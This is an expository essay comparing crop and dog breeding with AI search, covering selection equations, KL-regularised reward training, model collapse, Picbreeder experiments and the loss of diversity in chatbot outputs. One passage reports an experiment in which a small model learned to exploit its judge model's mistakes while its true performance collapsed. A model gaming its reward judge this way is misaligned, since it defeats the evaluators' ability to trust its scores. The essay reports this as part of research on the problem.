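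Mixtures have worked on a still larger scale. In East Germany, farmers increased the share of barley land planted with mixtures from zero in 1980 to 92% in 1990, and the severity of mildew, a fungal disease, fell from 50% to 10%. Other changes may have contributed, since this was not an experiment. In Japan, growers planted 94,000 hectares in 2005 with a mixture of lines that share the eating quality of a popular rice but differ in their resistance to blast, another fungal disease. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how managers change the mixture as new strains of the fungus appear. A fixed mixture might stop working once the fungus adapted to it.

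### Four conditions for a disaster

Uniform crops are common, but disasters on the scale of the Irish famine are rare. Whether uniformity leads to such a disaster depends on whether most of the crop shares a weakness, whether something is present that can exploit it, how much people depend on the crop, and whether they have a reserve.

| Case | Shared weakness | Matching threat | Dependence on the crop | Reserve | Result |
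|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish potatoes before 1845 | Yes | No | High among the poor | Little | No blight |
| Irish potatoes from 1845 | Yes | Yes | High among the poor | Little | About a million deaths |
| Potatoes elsewhere in Europe from 1845 | Yes | Yes | Lower | More other food | Less severe hunger |
| US maize in 1970 | Yes | Yes | Low for survival | Other food and normal seed | 15–16% of the crop lost |
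| Mixed rice in Yunnan | Only in part of the crop | Yes | High for farmers' income | Resistant hybrid rice | Little blast |

A shared weakness and a threat that exploits it are enough to ruin a crop, but whether people starve depends mostly on the other two conditions. According to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*, the blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than the Irish blight of the 1840s. Americans did not starve, because they had other food and much of their maize was animal feed.

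In 1970, the United States had food in reserve for the coming months and a replacement for the vulnerable corn. Poor Irish families in 1845 had neither kind of reserve, since the potatoes they meant to plant were rotting in the same stores as the ones they meant to eat. Wild Mexican plants already had genes for resistance, but breeders did not bring those genes into potatoes until decades later.

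Diversity can reduce more than one of these risks. *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (National Research Council, 1993) observes that epidemics and drought can strike any variety, old or new, but may do less damage where farmers grow a range of crops and landraces. Growing several crops reduces dependence on each one, even if each is a single uniform variety. An Irish family that grew oats as well as Lumper potatoes would have had something to eat in 1846, although its potatoes would have been no more resistant to blight.

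The shared weakness is usually the hardest condition to recognise in advance. Irish farmers could see that their potatoes differed in shape and taste, and American farmers could compare the yields of dozens of hybrids, but neither group could tell from this how the plants would respond to a disease that had not yet arrived. Arny and Worf could identify the weakness in cms-T only because a fungus that exploited it was already in Wisconsin's fields.

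## Which parts of breeding have a counterpart in AI search, and which have none?

Breeding narrows a gene pool because selection makes favoured alleles more common and chance removes others when there are few parents. Both processes also occur in AI systems, where they follow much the same equations. Counterparts for the people and institutions of breeding are harder to find, and the closest ones depend on the type of search.

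Picbreeder's users evolved images by hand, while chatbot developers train a single model to score well on a reward model. Other programs keep an archive of earlier results and start new searches from them, often with no person making the choices. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes one family of these programs, quality-diversity algorithms, which look for the best solution within each of many niches and also try to open up new niches. For example, a program that designs walking robots might keep its fastest heavy robot even if every light robot is faster.

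| Breeding | Image evolution by hand | Training on a reward model | Archive-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene pool | Networks behind the images on the screen | Answers that the model has a realistic chance of giving | Everything in the archive |
| Parent | Image that the user picks | | Stored find from which the search starts again |
| Breeder | User | Raters, and developers who set up the training | Rule that decides what to keep |
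| Breed standard | | Reward model | Separate measure of quality for each niche |
| Popular sire | Image that many users build on | Base model from which many developers start | Find to which the search keeps returning |
| Generation | One screen of images | New starting model | |

Three parts of breeding each lack a counterpart in one of these searches. Picbreeder's users had no written standard, and the same person could look for faces one day and cars the next. Training on a reward model has no parents, because answers don't produce other answers. When an answer scores well, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. An archive has no generations, because old finds remain available alongside new ones.

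The reward model closely matches a breed standard. Under the American bulldog standard, the face should be as short as possible, and a reward model usually has no built-in stopping point either. But a reward model scores every answer in the same way, unlike dog show judges, who can interpret a written standard differently.

Base models resemble popular sires because they pass on all their traits, including the bad ones. Gilestro notes that the public repository Hugging Face held more than three million models by 2026, and that developers had built most models in such repositories from a few base models.

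### The equation for selection

Suppose a population contains several kinds that reproduce without sex, so every offspring is of the same kind as its parent. If p is a kind's share of the population and w is its average number of offspring, its share in the next generation is

p' = p × w / (mean w)

A kind becomes more common if its w is above the population mean and rarer if it is below. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so it also applies to images on a screen or to the answers a model gives. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) starts from this kind of equation and shows that natural selection and most methods of training neural networks share one mathematical structure.

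In a hypothetical search, ten kinds of image start out equally common. People pick one kind 1.2 times as often as each of the others, and each kind's share of the next round equals its share of the picks. The effective number of kinds is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is 10 when all ten kinds are equally common and close to 1 when one kind dominates.

| Rounds | Share of the favoured kind | Share of each other kind | Effective number of kinds |
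|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 22% | 8.7% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 41% | 6.6% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 81% | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 99.4% | 0.07% | 1.0 |

The preference is mild. In the first round, the favoured kind rises only from 10% to 11.8% of images, which a user would hardly notice. After 20 rounds, four images in five are of that kind, but all ten kinds still exist, so someone who counted only the kinds would see no loss. After 40 rounds, each of the other nine appears about once in 1,500 images.

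Hitchhiking can also spread more traits when there is no sexual reproduction. Dogs' paired chromosomes exchange segments, so a favoured coat allele carries only its neighbours with it, but when a search copies its favourites whole, all their traits spread. If people like faces and the first good face happens to be blue, blue will spread too, at least until random changes produce faces in other colours.

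### Reward training as a single dose of selection

Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's output probabilities are from the starting model's. The training objective is to maximise the average reward minus this penalty.

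*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. Let p be an answer's probability under the starting model, p' its probability after training and r its reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This is the case when r − β × log(p'/p) has the same value for every answer, which gives

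p' ∝ p × exp(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled so that they add up to one. This is the equation for selection with w = exp(r/β). Training to the optimum therefore has the same effect on the model's answers as one round of selection, though the round can be very strong. If the favoured kind in the example had a reward 0.365 higher than the others and β were 0.1, one training run would raise its share from 10% to 81%, the same increase as 20 rounds of picking by hand.

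GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely at first and differ in reward by 0.01, a β of 0.1 makes the better one about 1.1 times as likely as the other. A β of 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so the model effectively gives only one answer.

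Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. So a good answer that was rare at the start stays rare compared with an equally good one that was common, whatever the value of β.

### Why repeated rounds matter

A fixed starting model and a fixed β limit how far this selection can go. Training for longer brings the model closer to the optimum but doesn't move the optimum. The limit offers little protection if β is very small, though. Dog breeding has no such fixed starting point, since each generation starts from the last one and not from the breed's founders.

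It also disappears if developers keep replacing the starting model. If they train with a β of 0.1, treat the result as the new starting model and repeat with the same rewards, then after five runs the probabilities are proportional to p × exp(5r/0.1), the same as after a single run with a β of 0.02. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that repeated updates of the reference model can accumulate this tilt towards high rewards.

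*Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines a penalty for moving away from a reference model with periodic resets of that reference, partly to keep long training runs stable and partly to stop the model from concentrating on a few answers. Between resets, the penalty limits this narrowing, but each reset lets the model move further from where it began. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues find that such resets can help keep the reward model accurate. They also note that some recent projects drop the penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answers.

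Without a penalty, the optimum contains only the answers with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as only counteracting that goal. Under idealised training without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a constant rate. The same is true in the example with ten kinds, where the ratio of the favoured kind to each of the others grows by a factor of 1.2 every round.

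### Users who pick their favourites

People can also apply repeated selection to a model without training it against a reward model. The image service Midjourney produces four images for each request, and users can enlarge the one they like best. One public dataset, JourneyDB, contains only images that users enlarged. A developer who trains a new model on such a dataset uses the users' favourites much as a breeder uses the animals chosen as parents.

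In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeatedly train new models on the images users pick. They assume that users are more likely to pick images with higher rewards and that each new model learns the selected images perfectly. If users choose from a very large number of images, each round multiplies the share of each kind of image by exp(r), where r is its reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as reward training with a β of 1/t, even though nobody has built a reward model. With only four images to choose from, selection is weaker, and no kind can become more than four times as common in one round.

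These results resemble the breeder's equation because the guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to how much the rewards of the current images still vary. Progress therefore slows as the images become more alike. In the end, only the kinds with the highest reward remain. If several kinds tie, they all survive in their original proportions.

Ferbach and colleagues also studied what happens if each new model trains on a mixture of users' favourites and real images. This works like regularly crossing a breed with animals from outside. Applying their equation to the ten kinds, and assuming that the real images contain all ten equally, gives the following long-run results:

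| Real images in each round | Long-run share of the favoured kind | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 51% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 12% | 9.9 |

A closed loop therefore ends with a single kind of image, while a loop with 10% real images keeps much more variety indefinitely. A stronger preference would require a larger share of real images to keep as much variety.

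Disagreement between people doesn't necessarily preserve variety. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs and the public then filters what the owner releases. If the owner and the public share some favourites, only those survive in the long run. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public can only choose among them. The proofs assume that tastes never change and that the model's output comes to dominate the training data.

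Dog breeders with different tastes preserved variation in the species only because they kept separate populations. In this model, the owner and the public both filter the same population, so each removes what only the other likes.

### Drift and model collapse

A model can also lose kinds of output that are just as good as the ones it keeps. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a study of models trained on the output of earlier models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises the three sources of error they identified: a finite sample misses some outputs, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit. Only the first is equivalent to genetic drift.

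The mathematics of that first error is almost the same as for animals. In Gilestro's minimal model, each generation learns from n outputs of the previous one. Heterozygosity, here the chance that two random outputs are of different kinds, shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per generation, compared with 1/(2N_e) for animals. With 200 outputs per generation, a line of models loses about 39% of its heterozygosity in 100 generations, even if nobody prefers any kind of output.

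Two types of neural network that Gilestro tested lost variety more slowly than expected from drift, because they gave some probability to things they had never seen. An image generator lost it faster, because it exaggerated whatever was already common. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen generations of training on its own output, it drew only a single blurred shape. When Gilestro made 10% of the training images real, all thirty kinds survived.

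Protection against drift depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the dataset. In the minimal model, ten real examples per generation maintain about 95% of the original heterozygosity, however much synthetic data there is. In the selection example with ten kinds, however, the share of real images determined the result, so adding a fixed number of them would help less as the dataset grew. A developer who relied on the rule for drift could therefore badly underestimate how much real data a preference-driven search needs.

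Average heterozygosity is also a poor indicator of whether rare outputs remain. An output that makes up one in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Barley's average diversity likewise revealed little about how many rare variants the crop had lost.

Later work is less bleak than the word "collapse" suggests. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) finds at least eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies developers who keep the old data and add synthetic data to it. Under standard statistical assumptions, they can avoid collapse even if the share of real data falls towards zero, provided the samples are large enough for the number of training rounds. The paper also shows that without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

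*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive generations of simple networks can settle on well-structured data and stay there, though its theory doesn't yet cover more realistic networks. By contrast, diversity is certain to disappear in an experiment in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025). The paper argues that researchers should study what happens in a single chain of models, because developers don't have the resources to train many chains and average them. Similarly, conservationists have only one population of an endangered species to save.

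Drift and selection can also act together, as they probably did in the Illinois maize. Yoon, Hu and colleagues repeatedly trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures (*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, 2024). Picture quality fell within six rounds in every setting they tried. Even when 90% of the images in the mix were real, a standard measure of distance from the original pictures doubled.

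The most important factor was a setting that controls how closely a picture follows the user's request. Users often choose a high value because the results look appealing. Yoon and colleagues modelled this choice with the breeder's equation, as if a breeder kept only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail. The model predicted how the pictures would change. Their average fine detail kept rising, while the variation between them levelled off without disappearing. People's taste acted through a default setting, without anyone having to pick individual pictures.

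Chance can also remove good answers during reward training. In one common method, GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this on a simple task with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, the model ended up giving only one. One answer happened to come up more often in the early samples, so training reinforced it more, which made it come up even more often.

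Two idealised analyses differ on how GRPO affects the mix of correct answers. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so only random sampling can shift them. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by Rad, Filom and colleagues, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually takes over. Neither analysis finds anything in the method that protects variety. Because both model training that rewards correctness, they also show that a search can narrow without human taste.

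### No recessive alleles

Inbreeding does harm mainly by pairing recessive alleles that do little damage in a single copy. Gilestro compares a model to a single chromosome, which carries only one variant of each gene. A model has no second copy that could hide a harmful variant, so inbreeding depression has no direct counterpart in AI search.

In Gilestro's experiments, combining models did damage when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had been trained for longer on different tasks. In one test, two language models learned opposite conventions for the same ambiguous requests, such as whether "sort this list" means ascending or descending order. Each parent scored 23–25% on these requests, while models made by averaging the parents' weights scored 2–16%.

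AI search has no counterpart to inbreeding depression, one of the ways a narrow gene pool does harm. This weakens the claim that search steered by human taste becomes fragile, but not the claim that it narrows. A shared weakness can also be disastrous without inbreeding depression, as it was for the Lumper potato, which grew well until blight arrived.

Selecting for a trait can still harm a model, as selecting for flat faces harms dogs. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, with another model as the judge. In one run, the small model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and its true performance collapsed, which breeders would call a correlated response.

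### Directed changes

A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score. In Frank's equation, the response to selection depends on how strongly a trait affects success and how much the population varies in that trait. If all the dogs have the same alleles for leg length, the breeder can't select for longer legs. Gradient descent works from the slope at a single point, so it can change a model even in respects where all existing models are the same.

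Developers can therefore make progress without a varied population of models, but this doesn't weaken the claim that preference-driven search narrows. The equation for reward training already describes the optimum of a directed method. That optimum can be very narrow, and better steering only gets the model to it sooner.

Undirected search may even preserve more variety. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights and combine them based on how well the results score. According to the paper's subtitle, evolution strategies gave broader reasoning coverage. The direction of the updates does not clearly affect fragility, which depends on the trained model's weaknesses.

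### Kinds that are not in the current population

A breeder with a closed studbook can only use alleles that some living dog carries, apart from new mutations, but a generator can produce something absent from its recent outputs, and perhaps from its training data. Yoon and colleagues argue that an image generator never truly loses an output, because it can still combine pixels in new ways.

This difference matters most for the claim of narrowing. It weakens the claim, but how much depends on how often new kinds of answer appear. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, reward training can't create a kind of answer whose starting probability is zero. A language model rarely gives a possible answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a chance of one in a billion will almost certainly not come up during training, so training can't reinforce it.

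New kinds must also survive selection. The figures for real images also apply to fresh proposals that contain all ten kinds in equal numbers. If 1% of each round consists of such proposals, the favoured kind still makes up 95% of the total, because people's choices remove the others nearly as fast as they are added.

The claim of fragility is largely unaffected, because an output can look entirely new and still have the old weakness, just as American maize hybrids with very different nuclear genes shared the same vulnerable cytoplasm.

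### Breeders who wanted uniformity

Much of the uniformity that kennel clubs and seed companies produced was intended. The clubs wanted the puppies of a breed to look alike, and the companies wanted to sell a predictable crop. Many people who steer an AI search want variety instead. Picbreeder's users, for example, often published an image because it was unlike anything they had seen. A search steered by such people may therefore narrow less than breeding did.

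When people have a taste for novelty, a kind becomes less attractive as it becomes more common. Suppose people still prefer one kind by 1.2 to 1, but each kind's appeal is also divided by its current share. The favoured kind's share then settles at 11.8%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar rule for training, in which developers divide each reward by the probability of the outcome.

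Ordinary reward training can produce uniformity that nobody wanted. A reward model typically scores one answer at a time, so ten copies of the best answer get a higher total than ten different good ones. Even if every rater likes variety, they can't express that preference by comparing two single answers. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the training goal itself, not to a fault in how developers pursue it.

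Breeders wanted uniformity, which is a reason to expect less narrowing in AI searches where people reward novelty, but not in standard training on a reward model. The breeders' intent doesn't affect the claim of fragility, because a uniform crop is equally exposed to disease whether or not anyone meant it to be uniform.

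## Does steering by human taste narrow AI search in practice?

The equation for selection predicts that a search will narrow if people keep preferring the same kinds of result. But real users get bored, disagree with each other and copy what is popular, so the prediction needs checking against actual searches. Human choice produced great variety on Picbreeder, but chatbots trained on human preferences often give very similar answers.

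### Breeding pictures by hand

Picbreeder's users started each session with either an image from the archive or a set of random images, then bred from their favourites until they had something worth publishing. The random images were simple patterns because the networks that generated them had only five connections each. Half of all sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

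In his talk *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley says that more than 1,000 people used the site, which he helped to create, over seven years. They bred images of dolphins, planets, candles, a pig, a penguin and much else. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the vast majority of images Picbreeder's type of network can draw are uninterpretable blobs. Human choice therefore gave the archive far more recognisable variety than random sampling would have.

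Users had different tastes and could change their minds. Earle and colleagues describe one prolific user who kept to clean shapes and straight lines, while others liked insects or faces. If an egg turned into something like a teapot, a user could switch to breeding teapots.

### Aiming at a picture directly

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a program could find Picbreeder's images when given them as targets. They chose six images and ran 20 searches for each with Picbreeder's own software. A program, rather than a person, chose the parents by how closely they matched the target. It chose from 150 images in each generation, while a Picbreeder user chooses from fifteen, and could continue for up to 30,000 generations.

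| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The person who bred the eye looked at 12 screens, or 180 images. The one successful search for it went through about 726,000.

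Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to how little the targets resembled the images they evolved from. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A program that rewards likeness to a skull discards such images, whereas Picbreeder's users kept them because they liked them. A better measure of likeness would not help, since it would score the doughnut even lower. The measure did work in 19 of 20 runs when the program started with the right network structure for the simple pattern and only had to adjust its connections.

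However, Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them, and nobody had set out to breed the skull. They say a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. The 74 generations also count only the skull's own line of ancestors. If each of the 9,758 published images took a session of average length, users looked at about 3.2 million images in total, not far below the 4.5 million in one full automated run.

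Other automatic methods can reproduce these pictures. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network that draws a virtually identical skull, starting from a structure based on the Picbreeder network. Woolley and Stanley's result therefore applies to evolution towards one fixed target, and does not show that people are better at finding a given picture. It does help explain how users who followed changing interests found such varied pictures. A reward model differs from a target picture, but it too usually stays fixed during a training run, while a Picbreeder user's interests could change from one screen to the next.

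### Language models as the users

Picbreeder had no comparison group, so its archive alone cannot show which features of the site produced the variety. Earle and colleagues rebuilt it with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, in place of the users. This let the researchers change the choosers and keep everything else the same.

In most settings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the choices. It received up to 100 images from the archive at the start of each session and published one image at the end. Earle and colleagues ran 2,000 sessions for each setting and repeated this six times with different random seeds.

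They measured the resulting archives in four ways:

- Visual coverage measures how widely the images are spread. Software places similar images close together in an abstract space, and the researchers pick 100 images that are far apart. The score is the distance they must go from these 100 to reach every other image.
- Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.
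- Object recall measures how well the best available image matches each of 1,824 names of everyday objects.
- Tree balance describes the images' family tree. It is low if most sessions build on the same few images and their descendants, and high if the branches grow evenly.

Earle and colleagues imitated a crowd by having another model write up to 1,000 short personality descriptions and giving the chooser a random one in each session. One personality preferred images that look like faults on magnetic tape, and another was a bored teenager trying to break the system.

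| Choosers | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Object recall | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personalities | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 | 0.235 |
| 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 | 0.540 |
| Human users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 | 0.363 |

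With 1,000 personalities, the models closed about three quarters of the gap in visual coverage between the single chooser and the human users. Their semantic coverage was slightly above the human users', but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The semantic score also overstates the variety in these archives. Between 10% and 20% of their images were busy, mostly grey patterns that were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that these images act on the models like optical illusions, so that models with very different personalities all detect what they are selecting for. The captions may vary for the same reason, which would raise semantic coverage even though a person would see little but noise.

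Ten personalities did not clearly increase coverage. Each chooser could nearly always find an image it liked among the 100 offered, so it stayed in its own small part of the archive. One chooser, whose personality was to search for terracotta red, filled its part with almost identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, a chooser rarely found its own earlier work and had to start from another chooser's image. Variety therefore seems to have depended both on the number of tastes and on choosers with different tastes building on each other's images.

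### Was the single chooser narrow?

The single chooser's coverage was almost the same as that of random choices, so by this measure following one taste didn't narrow the search. But the random archive contained fewer recognisable objects, and coverage barely reflects how common each kind of image is. An archive with 1,900 foxes and 100 very different images can have the same coverage as one with no repeats. Earle and colleagues found dozens of near-copies of a few fox and fishbone shapes in the single chooser's archives.

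With other memory settings, the single chooser had much lower visual coverage than random choice. It could normally see the current step of the session and the one before it. When it could see only the current step, it kept publishing duplicates, and coverage fell to 0.527. When it could see ten previous steps, coverage was 0.512, and several archives filled up with pictures of soda cans seen from above.

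Replacing a quarter of the model's choices within sessions with random ones raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, without reducing object recall. Replacing all of them lost most of the gain in coverage and produced fewer recognisable objects. Tree balance never rose above 0.303 in these runs, because the model still chose each session's starting image from the archive and repeatedly picked the same ones. These images resemble popular sires in dog breeding, because their descendants came to fill the archive even when later choices were random.

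Human users also built on some images far more than others, and their tree was less balanced than that of the 1,000 personalities. A search can therefore build on some images much more than others and still reach a wide range of images.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Earle and colleagues told the models to breed images that resemble familiar objects, while Picbreeder's users could pursue anything they liked. All 1,000 personalities also ran on one model, and results differed between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and repeatedly bred images of mushrooms, and two small Qwen models produced only noise. Models released since then may choose differently again.

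### Showing people what is popular

People's tastes may pull a search in many directions when they choose independently, but people may follow each other if they can see what others have chosen. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 people recruited online in the United States.

The participants edited black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 squares. Each saw the 12 latest pictures in a collection, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 squares and added the result for the next person. The researchers ran 128 separate collections, which they called markets, for 60 generations each. The markets formed 64 pairs, and both markets in a pair started with the same picture. In one market of each pair, participants could see how often earlier participants had chosen each picture.

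Showing these counts reduced diversity by all three measures: how closely related the pictures were, how many squares differed between them, and how different their subjects were. The markets also took longer to move away from their starting pictures.

Success also became more unequal. Gautheron and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if people choose every picture equally often and close to 1 if nearly all the choices go to a single picture. It was 0.69 with counts and 0.61 without. They cite an earlier experiment with songs in which popularity information also made success more unequal, but they also cite two studies that found no such popularity bias on Twitter.

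A statistical model of the choices suggests that participants who didn't see the counts picked partly according to the picture itself and partly at random. When the counts were shown, following the crowd mostly replaced the random choices, which had given unpopular pictures a chance to leave descendants. The influence of the picture itself hardly changed.

The counts also made people more cautious in their own drawing. They lowered the odds that a participant turned a picture into something fundamentally different by 16% and raised the odds of extending an existing pattern by 18%. Dog breeders may similarly exaggerate the features of show winners, although this experiment involved much smaller steps and no judges.

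Another 486 people rated the pictures. In the first 48 generations, they found pictures from markets with popularity counts less beautiful and creative than those from markets without them. In the last 12, the difference shrank or reversed, but the evidence for a reversal is weak (p = 0.14, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven). Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while most pictures are poor, but later tend to spoil good ones. If that is right, popularity counts slow a search at first and later help preserve good pictures.

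This is the clearest evidence that a shared signal can narrow a search, because the paired conditions used the same task and starting pictures. But the researchers asked participants to try to get others to choose their work, which gave participants a reason to care about popularity that Picbreeder users might not have had. Pictures also disappeared from view after 12 generations, whereas Picbreeder kept everything.

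### A gallery of earlier successes

A larger but less controlled experiment took place online around Halloween 2024. In *Spook the Machine*, Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues (2026) invited visitors to frighten 89 AI characters by generating pictures. Each character had a phobia, such as a fear of deletion or of surveillance, and the language model GPT-4o judged how frightening each picture was. Successful pictures went into a gallery that later visitors to the same character could see. In total, 832 people made 15,719 pictures.

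Some characters rewarded pictures only for being scary. Visitors' requests to these characters became steadily easier to predict from the previous 20, as people repeated what had worked. Other characters also rewarded pictures for being unfamiliar, and requests to them showed no such trend. The two groups did not differ over the first 30 requests, but they clearly did over the next 40. The measure detects repeated wording and can't show whether the ideas behind the requests became narrower.

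Characters with the same phobia still ended up with different kinds of pictures, much as dog breeds together preserved variation that each breed had lost. This suggests that visitors were following their character's history, not just discovering what scares a machine in general. But Brinkmann and colleagues had no comparison group without a gallery, so they cannot be sure that seeing earlier successes caused the repetition.

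The judge in this experiment was a model, and its standard did not depend on the visitors' tastes. The visitors' requests narrowed or stayed varied depending on what it rewarded. This also matters for chatbots, because their developers decide what a reward model scores.

### Variety before and after preference training

Chatbot developers usually train a model first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's preferences between answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models from the two stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training on a reward model. The RLHF models coped better with requests unlike those in their training data, but their outputs were less diverse.

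The models in that study are now old, but later work points in the same direction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, while training directly on preferred and rejected answers reduced it. After that training, repeated answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA all had the same meaning. Some of this uniformity may be desirable, because the test consists of factual questions that people often get wrong, and a model should answer consistently when its answer is correct.

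Losing variety matters more in fiction, where there is no correct answer. Some models keep giving their characters the same few names, such as Elara or Elias.

Repetition also has causes other than preference training. Chatbots receive each request inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the template alone can make a model's stories more alike, even with settings that make its word choice more random. Some models also learn from text other chatbots wrote, and *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online commentary, notes that even models without preference training can pick up ChatGPT's habits from it.

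Training doesn't always make a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are too varied compared with the human data they should match. Supervised fine-tuning moved these models back towards the data, and it also made overly uniform models more varied. The paper also describes preference training as reducing diversity, so its results don't contradict the findings on that method.

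### Raters who like the familiar

Preference training could narrow a model even if raters judged only quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further cause, typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer text that seems familiar. Psychologists have long known of this tendency, and the paper reports it in collections of human preferences. Raters favoured answers that a model without preference training was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

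Without this bias, equally good answers would keep their relative probabilities during reward training. Now suppose raters add a bonus of α × log p to the reward, where p is the answer's starting probability. If all the answers are equally good, their probabilities after training are

p' ∝ p^(1 + α/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If α equals β, training squares all the starting probabilities and rescales them.

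The table shows what happens as β gets smaller when eight kinds of story are equally good, but one starts with a 30% share and the others with 10% each.

| Training | Share of the common kind | Share of each other kind | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 6.3 |
| β equal to α | 56% | 6.3% | 2.9 |
| β half of α | 79% | 2.9% | 1.6 |

The raters in this example find the common kind a little more familiar, though none of them thinks it is better written. Training amplifies the effect of that familiarity until the common kind dominates.

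Hiring more raters does not solve the problem, because averaging their ratings partly cancels the biases that differ between raters but leaves a bias they all share unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that such effects persist as the amount of preference data grows.

### Do different models give the same answers?

A user who finds one chatbot repetitive can try another, but this helps only if the other one gives different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and they report 25 of the models in detail. Each of the 25 answered every request 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

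Answers from the same model were very alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

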